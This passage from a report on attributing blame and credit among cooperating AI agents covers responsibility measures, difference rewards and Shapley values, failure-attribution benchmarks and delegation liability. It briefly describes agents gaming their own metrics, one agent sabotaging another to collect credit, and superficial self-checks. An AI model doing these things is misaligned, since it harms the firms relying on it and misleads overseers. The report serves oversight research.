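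Suppose B skips its check on a conversion that, as far as B can tell, has a 2% chance of being wrong. Skipping the check causes an overpayment only if the conversion is wrong, so B's degree of blame is 0.02. Suppose instead that C had reported only a 70% chance of US dollars and the invoice came from Toronto. In the earlier example, this evidence put the chance of Canadian dollars at 79%. If B skips the check despite this evidence, its degree of blame is 0.79, although the overpayment is the same.

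The answer also depends on whether the firm considers the information B had or the information it should have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a patient who dies after a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high if a competent doctor would have known the risk and measured the patient's blood pressure. A complete trace can show whether the Toronto address was in B's input, but not whether B should have looked it up.

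### Why assigned duties matter

A failure to act counts as a cause only if whoever failed to act was expected to do so. B's skipped check passes the but-for test because the overpayment would not have happened if B had checked the rate. The same is true of the firm's lawyer and of an unrelated agent that drafts marketing emails. B is different because the firm had given it the job of checking.

Halpern builds such expectations into the definition of causation by adding a notion of what is normal. If B normally checks every rate, skipping the check departs from the norm, while the lawyer's inaction does not. If the firm never assigned the check to anyone, it makes more sense to blame the design of the workflow than to blame B.

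Requiring a breach of duty also protects an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose agent D makes a fraudulent payment whenever C completes a conversion, and at no other time. C's correct conversion is then a but-for cause of the fraud. Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026) built this kind of trap into 600 simulated incidents. In every one, the attacker gave an innocent agent a degree of responsibility of 1. But the paper's method never classified the innocent agent as culpable, because it also requires the agent to have breached a duty.

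#### How Audita works

Every message between agents in Du and Chen's system carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it is meant to have. After a failure, the method takes four steps:

1. Discard messages whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a payment that the bank rejected.
2. Find the smallest sets of acts whose change would have prevented the failure, and grade each act by the size of its set. An act in a set of two gets 1/2.
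3. Run the task again with those acts changed, to confirm that the failure goes away.
4. Compare each agent's conduct with the duties that the operator registered for it.

Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach contributed to the failure. If agent C in a delegation chain gives a wrong rate, agent B copies it faithfully and the orchestrator pays, all three have a degree of responsibility of 1. But if only C breached a duty, only C is culpable. If B also had a duty to check the rate, both are culpable.

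Du and Chen tested the method on teams that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers injected some of the faults. The error in the table is the total gap between the degrees of responsibility a method assigned and the true ones.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
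| Changing a single step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, able to consult the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

The "true" degrees come from Du and Chen's own definition, which counts an agent as responsible only if it breached a duty. By that definition, a solver and the combining agent were jointly responsible in 138 of 145 failures, so a method that names one culprit was bound to score badly. With the duties removed, Audita did no better than a method that changes one step at a time, so its advantage comes mostly from using the same idea of responsibility as the "true" degrees. Its lead over Shapley values is also small compared with the variation between sets of problems, and Shapley values did better with the weakest of the three models tested (0.041 against 0.111).

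Verdicts depend heavily on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The test shows that Audita can apply a stated standard much more accurately than a language-model judge, but it can't show which standard is right.

One result depends less on this definition. In 300 simulated factory accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while language-model judges blamed someone in every run even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

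Under a standard based on duties, some losses have no culpable agent. C may follow every instruction and still produce a wrong rate. Du and Chen prove that if such honest errors are possible, no rule based only on the record of agents' conduct can both clear every agent that met its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. Whether the firm bears the $400 loss or recovers it from someone is a question of legal liability rather than causation.

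### Two ways to measure credit

A firm also needs to know which agents help, because an agent can hit its own target while making the whole task go worse. Suppose the firm rewards B for matching invoices without human help, and B accepts ten doubtful invoices that it would otherwise have escalated, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. B's score goes up, but the firm saves $200 in reviews and adds $800 in expected losses, which leaves it $600 worse off on average.

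#### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the whole team's result with what it would have been without the agent:

*D* = *G*(agent's action, others) − *G*(default action, others),

where *G* is the value of the overall result and the default action may be to do nothing. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea in the 1990s and 2000s. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. If the default for B is to escalate the ten doubtful invoices, its difference reward for accepting them is −$600.

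The term after the minus sign doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an action raises the agent's reward only if it raises *G* by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system with this alignment "factored", meaning that no agent can increase its own reward by making the overall result worse. Rewarding every agent with the full team result also makes the system factored, but *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that difference rewards are usually easier to learn from because they remove much of the noise from other agents' behaviour.

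*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* illustrates this with a simulation in which 168 agents each chose a night of the week to visit a bar that is worse when crowded. With difference rewards, the agents learned the best arrangement for the group, which puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents rewarded with the group's total also learned it, but in one version took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. With a conventional reward based on each agent's own night, the group's result was poor and got worse over time, presumably because no agent had a reason to stay on the crowded night.

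#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, imagines that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent gets the average improvement that it brings on joining, over all possible orders. For agent *i* in a team of *n*, this is

Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that excludes *i*, *s* is the number of agents in the group, and *v* is the value of what a group can achieve. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. Equal contributors get equal credit, an agent that never makes a difference gets none, and the credits add up to the total result. Difference rewards lack this last property. If a task needs both B and C, each has a difference reward of 1, although there is only one success to divide.

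Now suppose that paying an invoice needs B and either of two interchangeable converters, C1 and C2. The three can join in six orders. B completes the team in the four orders where at least one converter joins before it. C1 completes the team only in the order B, C1, C2, and C2 only in the order B, C2, C1.

| Measure of credit | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
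| Degree of responsibility for the success | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A firm that dismissed every agent with a difference reward of zero would lose both converters, and the task would fail. It can safely remove one, but the other's difference reward then rises to 1, so the firm has to recalculate after each removal. Shapley values avoid these zeros but also discourage redundancy. A single converter would get 1/2, while two would get a total of only 1/3, so a vendor paid by Shapley value would earn less if it supplied a backup.

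The backup's value becomes clear only over many invoices. If each converter independently fails on 10% of them and B never fails, one converter gives a success rate of 90% and two give 99%. C2's average difference reward is therefore 0.09. If each failure costs $400, C2 saves an average of $36 per invoice, even though its reward on most invoices is zero.

A careless calculation can also reward sabotage. If C2 blocks C1 and then supplies the rate itself, the payment succeeds. An investigator who removes only C2's answer, leaving C1 blocked, will find that the payment fails and give C2 full credit. The alignment argument no longer applies, because the comparison now depends on what C2 did. The investigator also has to undo the blocking.

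### Training teams of agents

Researchers have begun to use these measures to train teams of language models. The simplest training method rewards every agent whenever the team succeeds, so an agent that contributes nothing gets the same reward as the one that did the work.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents in which a "thinker" writes out reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. The thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score when it works alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. Results on other tests were mixed. One model's accuracy on a set of competition problems was 45.0% with the new reward and 57.5% with the shared one. The new reward also requires extra runs,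 and the researchers did not give the shared reward the same amount of computing.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trained a planner and the workers it delegates to. Its formula for credit removes one worker at a time from a completed run, which makes it a difference reward, although the paper describes the credit as based on Shapley values. Average accuracy on four sets of questions was 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best method without individual credit. The share of worker calls that harmed the result fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%.

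By this measure, more than 80% of calls made no difference. Many were probably a waste of money, but some may have been backups like C1 and C2. Removing one call at a time can't distinguish wasted calls from backups, so a firm should be careful about cutting all such calls at once.

Only *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main measures within one team. Three GPT-5 agents discussed cases of rare disease, and the researchers used credit scores to decide which of the agents' remarks to save as advice for later cases. They did not change the models. The team ranked the right diagnosis first in 40% of cases with difference rewards, 39% with a simple split based on a judge's ratings, and 35% with approximate Shapley values. With each method, the right diagnosis was among the top ten in 74 or 75% of cases.

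Hu and colleagues suggest that Shapley values spread credit too widely, giving more credit to remarks that built consensus than to the few that settled the diagnosis. That is plausible, but the researchers estimated the Shapley values from a sample of orderings, which adds noise. The one-point lead of difference rewards over the simple split is also too small to mean much.

Some newer methods give credit for parts of an agent's work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (November 2026) uses Shapley values to split credit for a finding among the agents that reported it, and blames each wrong claim on the agent that made it. On an invoice, agents B and C could share credit for matching the supplier correctly, while C alone would take the blame for reporting the wrong currency.

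### Re-running tasks with random outcomes

All these measures require the result of something that didn't happen, which researchers can estimate by rerunning the task with one agent's work changed. With ten agents, difference rewards need 11 versions of the task: the original and one for each agent. Exact Shapley values need all 1,024 possible teams. The running time of Audita's exact search also roughly doubles with each additional act considered, from about a second for eight acts to a minute for 14.

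One run of each version is rarely enough, because agents can behave differently each time. Suppose a payment succeeds 90% of the time with C's work and 80% of the time without it. The firm needs about 100 runs of each version for that gap to be statistically significant. With ten agents, difference rewards would take about 1,100 runs and exact Shapley values over 100,000. The but-for question also becomes a question about probability, since a correct rate from C might only have made the overpayment less likely. When a model's behaviour can't be reproduced exactly, Audita therefore repeats the run and reports how much the risk fell, with a confidence interval.

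Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, reduce the computation needed by starting from the middle of a run. They keep everything before a given message, replace that message with another that the same agent might have written, and let the later agents finish the task. In a two-agent team, four runs per alternative ranked the alternatives nearly as well as 16 did. The four-run ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from a separate set of 16 runs, compared with 0.73 between two sets of 16. For a model trained to predict the values without re-running the task, the correlation was only 0.29.

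The method did much worse in some longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the first agent's message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. This was mainly because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the result in the longest chain, so there was little to measure. Length was not the only factor, since a workflow with four turns reached 0.46.

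The two-agent team reached 82.8% accuracy on MATH500 when trained with these credits, compared with 74.5% when trained with a reward shared across the whole run. However, this test had a tight limit on answer length. With a longer limit, the average gain over the untrained model on four tests was 2.3 points, about one point more than with a method that predicts values. The large gain on MATH500 may therefore partly reflect learning to give shorter answers.

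Researchers can also reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in the original and the changed run, so that many chance events affect both equally and cancel out in the comparison. When the two results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference falls by 90%, so about 10 runs can give the same precision as 100 runs with independent random numbers. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this method to training agents. The method works when tools always return the same result for the same input, or when the researchers have stored the results.

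Re-running a real payment is harder. Chen and colleagues note that a restart is exact only if the trace includes everything that affects later steps, including tool results, stored memory and the orchestrator's choices of which agent to call. A trace can't restore the outside world, so the firm would need to simulate the bank and suppliers, and the answers would be only as accurate as the simulation.

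### What the agent is compared with

Every method above compares what an agent did with something else it might have done, and there are several reasonable choices. Suppose C converts the Toronto invoice correctly:

- If C would otherwise have left the amount in the wrong currency, the firm would have lost $400, so C's credit is $400.
- If C would have returned nothing and B would have sent the invoice to a person, C's credit is the $20 cost of the review.
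- If the comparison is with C's average conversion, and 10% of those lead to a $400 loss, the credit is $40.
- If the comparison is with another correct conversion, the credit is zero.

Deleting an agent's message can also distort the credit, because the agents that follow receive an input they would never normally see. For example, B might behave strangely when the rate is missing. Chen and colleagues show that the distortion shifts the credit for all of C's possible messages by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which of them ranks highest. But the shift can differ between agents, and extra runs don't remove it, so comparing C with B is unreliable.

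The best comparison depends on the decision. If the firm is deciding whether to keep paying for C, it should compare C with what it would use instead, such as a $20 review. To train C, it should compare C's answer with others C might have given. To decide whether C is to blame, it has to compare C's work with what its instructions required. The firm should write down those instructions and the comparison before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each vendor will have reason to argue for the version that clears its own agent.

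## What failure records reveal about the responsible agent

After a real failure, the firm has only a trace, and someone has to read it and decide which step went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. They test attribution software on traces in which experts have marked the responsible agent and the decisive error.

### The Who&When records

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the data set that much of the later work uses. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems that answered questions by searching the web and reading files. One system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. A program generated the other 126 teams, each for a single question.

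An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change. If a trace has several such errors, only the earliest counts. When C gives a wrong exchange rate and B skips the check that would have caught it, Who&When would record only C's error. The experts did not re-run the tasks, so their labels are judgements about what would have happened.

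Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until the model found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The figures for random guessing in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) average about 24% for the agent and 14% for the step over the 184 logs. So the early methods were useful for finding the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step.

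### Failures of checking

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by what went wrong rather than by who was responsible. They used a language model they had validated against human labels to sort failures in 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks into 14 types. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result.

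Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of all failures, checked the result incompletely or not at all in 8.2%, and checked it wrongly in 9.1%. Many checkers were superficial, such as those that confirmed a program compiled without testing whether it did what the user wanted. Adding a check against the overall goal to one system improved its task success by 15.6%, which supports checking the final payment against what the firm owes.

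These records are limited evidence about responsibility. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out that they label types of failure but not the steps at fault. They also come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes other types of failure that arise only when agents work for different principals or keep private records, as they would if the firm bought B and C from separate vendors.

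### Charging the checker

If one agent makes an error and another fails to catch it, a benchmark has to decide which agent was responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule from Who&When in its benchmark, TraceElephant, and looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the error, the system could still recover until that agent missed it, so TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker.

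Suppose C labels the Toronto invoice as US dollars and B's instructions say to confirm the currency. TraceElephant would name B as the responsible agent, while Who&When would name C. If nobody had the job of checking the currency, both would name C. Like Audita, TraceElephant bases responsibility on assigned duties, so a vague instruction such as "review the work" could make B answerable for almost anything. An attribution tool's accuracy on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

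#### What hidden inputs cost

TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems, including Magentic-One and a coding agent. Who&When records mainly what agents wrote, but TraceElephant also records everything each agent received. Chen and colleagues gave an investigating agent, built on GPT-4o, different parts of the trace:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
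| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The unrounded results with full traces were 65.9% and 30.3%. Hiding information hurt the search for the step most, and the Toronto invoice shows why. If B sent C the supplier's address, C ignored evidence that the dollars were Canadian. If B sent only "$1,400", the fault may lie in the hand-off. C's output is the same in both cases, so only its input can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be attributed reliably from outputs alone.

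These tests gave the investigating agent the right answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks. Without that information, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A firm investigating a payment will often already know the right amount, so the higher figures, from tests that supplied the answer, are probably the fairer guide.

#### What re-running added

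In another version, the investigating agent chose up to three suspected errors and tested them. It re-ran the task up to each suspected step, changed that step's input to steer the acting agent away from the error, and watched the next three steps. Accuracy rose to 66.7% for identifying the responsible agent and 33.3% for identifying the faulty step, or about six more steps correctly identified out of 220.

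The gain may be small because the test covered only three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because many corrected runs later failed for other reasons. An improvement within those steps suggests that the suspected step was wrong, but it does not suggest that correcting it would have saved the task. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for running such corrections instead of only reasoning about them.

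### Following an error through the trace

A wrong figure can appear in a dozen later steps, and a model that reads the log may pick any of them. Liao and colleagues try to separate the source from the copies by modelling how errors spread. On the Toronto invoice, their method would work like this:

1. **Find where the failure shows.** A language model works out from the task what a correct result requires, then looks through the last five steps for the final answer. Here that is the orchestrator's payment of US$1,400.
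2. **Map who used what.** The software divides the trace into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. The payment used B's match, and B's match used C's conversion.
3. **Follow the error.** The software goes back along the links from the payment. The model then reads the linked steps in order and labels where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. C introduces the wrong currency, and B and the orchestrator pass it on. The model also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
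4. **Choose candidates.** The model keeps at most two suspects from the spread of errors and two from the loops.
5. **Imagine each correction.** For each suspect, the model judges whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure. Written rules help to settle close cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out.

The table compares the results on Who&When with those of simpler methods and of CHIEF, an earlier method that also builds a graph of causes.

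| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Error-propagation modelling | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Both structured methods are far better than reading the log in one go, but the difference between them is small. The lead of 3.5 percentage points in identifying the failed step amounts to two of the 58 hand-built logs.

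The search for loops matters mostly for the generated teams. Without it, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on those teams but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the hand-built team. This may be because generated teams get stuck more often.

The last stage relies on the model's judgement and does not re-run anything, so it takes little compute and is safe to use on payments. But if the model also interprets "$" as US dollars, it could clear C and attribute the failure to someone else.

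### Results with newer models

Many of these results depend on old models. The generated teams in Who&When ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find the errors. When they tried three newer open-weight models, step accuracy on the generated teams was only about 40%. The researchers may have fitted their prompts to GPT-4o, so the low accuracy doesn't show that newer models are worse at the task.

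Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) provide a more current comparison in *CoLFA*. They ran ten earlier methods and their own on two recent low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. They also ran six of the eleven methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

CoLFA starts from the final result and selects the steps that helped produce it. It links steps through hand-offs and recurring numbers, names or phrases. For example, an invoice number could connect the payment to B's match and C's conversion. The model then reads those steps in detail, along with a short overview of the whole run, and identifies the agent and step in a single call.

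With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA found the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46.2%. Error-propagation modelling with GPT-4o found them in 69.0% and 44.6% of the same 184 logs. The results are nearly equal, but CoLFA had the advantage of seeing the correct answers to the tasks. The evidence still has to be organised, even for a newer model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simply read the whole log, it found the right step in 28.3% of cases, but in only two of the 58 hand-built logs.

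Published results may also be too optimistic. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CHIEF found the right step in 10 to 14% of the hand-built logs, compared with its published 29.3%. They used different models and had to adapt some methods, which may explain part of the gap. But Chen and colleagues failed to reproduce the published results of four other methods. Luo and colleagues did not test error-propagation modelling, so its results still need an independent check.

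Errors in long traces remain difficult to locate. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, CoLFA identified the exact step marked as the error in 23.6% of cases at best. It came within five steps of the marked error 36.2% of the time.

#### Whether a suggestion saves time

Experts spent 27 minutes on each Who&When failure, which would cost about $27 at $60 an hour. Suppose a tool suggests the step at fault, and an engineer needs five minutes, or $5, to confirm or reject it, then reads the whole log if the suggestion is wrong. At 46% accuracy, the average cost is about $20, so the tool saves $7 per failure. At the 14% accuracy of the first methods, the average cost would be about $28, more than working without the tool.

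This assumes that the engineer can recognise a wrong suggestion, which none of the results above establish. Luo and colleagues also note that they have not tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies makes the tasks succeed.

#### Newer agents fail differently

The kinds of failure also change as agents improve. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) examined 200 failures on data-analysis tasks. The most common problem for GPT-5.5 was writing the wrong analysis (44.0% of its failures), while for the weaker Kimi-K2.6 it was finding the right data (40.7%). *Diagnosing with Insights* adds that stronger agents may repair their early mistakes, so an error that caused a task to fail in 2024 might now do no harm. A firm that changes its model should therefore collect new failure records before deciding what to fix.

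### Errors that researchers plant

Experts are slow to diagnose failures, so some researchers create failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 such failures. To make each one, researchers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The resulting labels have a firmer basis than an expert's opinion because the researchers observed the run with and without the error.

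Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in Who&When Pro that help to predict the label. On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. The classifier had no information about what happened after each turn, so it was probably recognising the style of the planted errors. A firm choosing an attribution tool should ask how accurate it is on natural failures.

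### When experts disagree

All these accuracy figures treat the expert's label as the right answer. In TraceElephant, the experts' first independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. The experts agreed on every label after discussion, but the labels they agreed on could still be wrong.

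Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several valid explanations. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs, in which three experts separately marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%. In one example, one analyst faults an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

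Some of that disagreement probably comes from carelessness. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so two of them could agree on the main error and still differ on minor ones. But the results suggest that a method can pick a reasonable step and still get no credit from a test that accepts only one answer.

MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores how closely a model's ranking matches on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. Their conclusion is partly convincing, but their measure gives partial credit, and a score of 0.44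 still leaves a lot of room for error on long logs.

#### One place to start

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, defend the single label because a team repairing the system can't start everywhere at once, and they call the decisive error the most actionable point for repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar advice for developers to read at least 100 traces, note the first thing that went wrong in each, group the notes into five to ten themes, and fix the most frequent.

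This is a good reply for repairs. MP-Bench also gives the team a starting point, the step that most experts marked, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem. A repair team can also tolerate wrong labels if it has enough labels overall. Suppose C caused 60 of 100 failures and B caused 40, and a tool identifies the right one 70% of the time. It will name C about 54 times and B about 46 times, so the team will probably start with C, although these counts understate the gap.

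The argument doesn't apply to deciding who pays. If the firm used the same tool to decide which vendor to bill, it would send 30 of the 100 bills to the wrong one. To divide the bill fairly, it needs to identify every step that contributed to the failure, and the graded responsibility described in the previous section suits that better than naming a single agent.

### Three reasons an attribution can fail

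If the trace doesn't include what C received, analysis can't reveal whether B sent the address. The firm can record more, but only what it can see. If C belongs to a vendor, the firm may have only C's answer. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from several organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

In other cases the trace is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. An early planning mistake may look harmless until much later. On Magentic-One's failures, the investigating agent in TraceElephant found 52% of the decisive steps that were in the last third of the trace, but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of them were. More logging won't help here, so the firm needs better methods for finding the decisive step, or it needs to rerun the task repeatedly, correcting one step each time.

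A failure may also have no decisive error. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice by email and through a web portal, and a different agent handles each. Both agents check the invoice, see that it is unpaid, and pay it a second later. Stopping either payment would have prevented the loss, but each agent followed its instructions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. The firm should change the workflow, for example by having agents reserve an invoice before they pay it.

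Several real errors can also combine so that correcting any one of them would not save the task. In that case, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead allows several pairs of agent and error for each failure. It first checks the full trace for a type of error, and only then identifies which agents are responsible. Checking the full trace helps with errors that are invisible in one agent's log, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions.

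The benchmarks can't show how often a failure has no decisive error. Who&When had experts name one agent and one step for every failure, and Who&When Pro discarded every planted error that wasn't decisive. A tool developed on such data will tend to name someone whatever happened, as the language-model judges did in Du and Chen's simulated accidents.

A firm can often tell the three problems apart by experiment. If restoring the missing inputs shows which step caused the failure, the problem was incomplete records. If the trace is complete and correcting one step reliably makes the task succeed, that step caused the failure but was hard to find. If no single correction does so, the firm should look at combinations of steps and at the design of the workflow.

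### What a trace must contain

TraceElephant's format is a good starting point for a firm's own records. Adding what the firm would need to repeat a run, a useful trace contains:

- the original task, and the instructions, tools and duties of every agent
- the version and settings of each model
- the system's code, including the rules for choosing which agent acts next
- for each step, the agent that acted, the complete input it received and the output it returned
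- for each tool call, the tool, the exact request, the result and whether the call succeeded
- any stored memory and outside data that the agents used, such as the exchange rate at that moment

An agent's complete input is easy to overlook. A chat log shows that B wrote a message before C answered, but the software may have shortened B's message or left it out of what C saw. Chen and colleagues captured the inputs without changing the agents, by routing every request to the language model through a program that saved the request and the reply. To find out who authorised the payment, the firm also needs records of identity and permission.

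Complete traces are sensitive because they can contain bank details, contracts and personal data. Chen and colleagues removed personal identifiers and suggest replacing other sensitive fields with codes. If the same value always gets the same code, an investigator could still see that two agents received the same account number. But coding the supplier's address would hide the clue that the invoice was Canadian, so the firm should keep the original trace under restricted access for as long as it might need to investigate.

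### What failures alone cannot show

Failure records alone can't show which behaviour makes failure more likely. Suppose the firm finds that B skipped its exchange-rate check in 40 of 50 failed payments. The firm also needs to know how often B skipped the check in payments that succeeded. If B skipped it in 760 of 950 successful payments, the failure rate is 5% with or without the check. If B skipped it in only 95 of them, the failure rate is about 30% without the check and 1% with it.

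Failure counts alone don't show which agents are least reliable. In TraceElephant, agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on outside systems were responsible for roughly half of the failures, and orchestrators and planners for 18 to 29%. The agents that act on outside systems may be less reliable, or they may do more of the work.

Attribution tests also start from a run that has already failed. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that they therefore don't measure whether a tool could warn of a failure during a run without raising too many false alarms. A method that finds the bad step in every failed payment might also flag a step in most of the successful ones. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors in both successful and failed traces to see which ones later agents absorb and which ones spread.

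The firm's own collection will also leave out the failures that nobody noticed. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were silent: the run finished without an error message, but the result was wrong. The Toronto overpayment would count as a silent failure. The firm should also keep the traces of apparently successful payments and have people check a random sample, as in the weekly audit of accepted matches.

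## Proposals and laws on who answers for a sub-agent's work

A firm can know which step went wrong and still not know who has to pay for it. If C mislabelled the Toronto invoice, the firm might recover its $400 from C's supplier, from B's supplier or from nobody. Researchers have proposed ways for the companies in a chain to decide this before work starts. If the companies haven't done so, the answer depends on laws that mostly predate AI agents.

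### A procedure for delegating

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework that covers a delegated task from the first split to the final payment. On the invoices, it would work like this:

1. **Split the task until each part is checkable.** The orchestrator hands over a part only if someone can verify the result precisely. "Deal with this invoice" fails that test, so the orchestrator splits it into converting the amount, matching the order and preparing the payment. If a part is still too subjective or too expensive to check, the orchestrator splits it again.
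2. **Agree on terms.** Before C starts, B and C settle what C must deliver, how B will check it, how often C reports progress, and what C owes if it fails. The terms also protect C, for example by giving it compensation if B cancels.
3. **Narrow the permissions.** B gives C access only to what the conversion requires, such as the amount, currency and address on one invoice.
4. **Check the result.** B can test C's conversion itself, hire an outside auditor, verify a cryptographic proof, or have several agents answer and reward those in the majority.
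5. **Pass signed reports upward.** B signs a summary of C's performance and sends it to the orchestrator along with its own match.

The orchestrator then checks B's match and confirms that B verified C's conversion. The orchestrator has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal which supplier it uses. Liability follows the contracts, so the firm claims its loss from B, even if B's subcontractor C caused it, and B claims from C.

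The paper proposes this design but reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that such chains make fewer errors or that the checks are worth doing. It also predicts that some tasks will be too small to justify the negotiation and verification.

The first step may also be impossible for some tasks. Deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is believable takes judgement, and splitting the decision into five parts may leave each part just as hard to check.

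Signed reports have a different weakness, because B's signature proves only that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since. If B also reads "$" as US dollars, it will sign a favourable report on C's wrong conversion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify B's checking process, which would help if the certifier tested B on foreign invoices.

Claims may also shrink as they pass down the chain. Suppose the firm recovers $400 from B's supplier, but the contract with C's supplier limits damages to $100. B's supplier then bears the other $300. If B's supplier has gone bankrupt, the firm may recover nothing, because it has no contract with C's supplier.

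Common protocols for connecting agents did not support most of this procedure when the paper appeared in February 2026. In A2A, Google's protocol for agent communication, a task marked "completed" needed no further verification, and the protocol had no standard place to attach a proof or a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment protocol, let a principal sign a spending limit, but it couldn't hold the money until the work passed a check. A limit taken from the purchase order wouldn't have stopped the Toronto overpayment, because the order also read "$1,400".

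### Liability firebreaks

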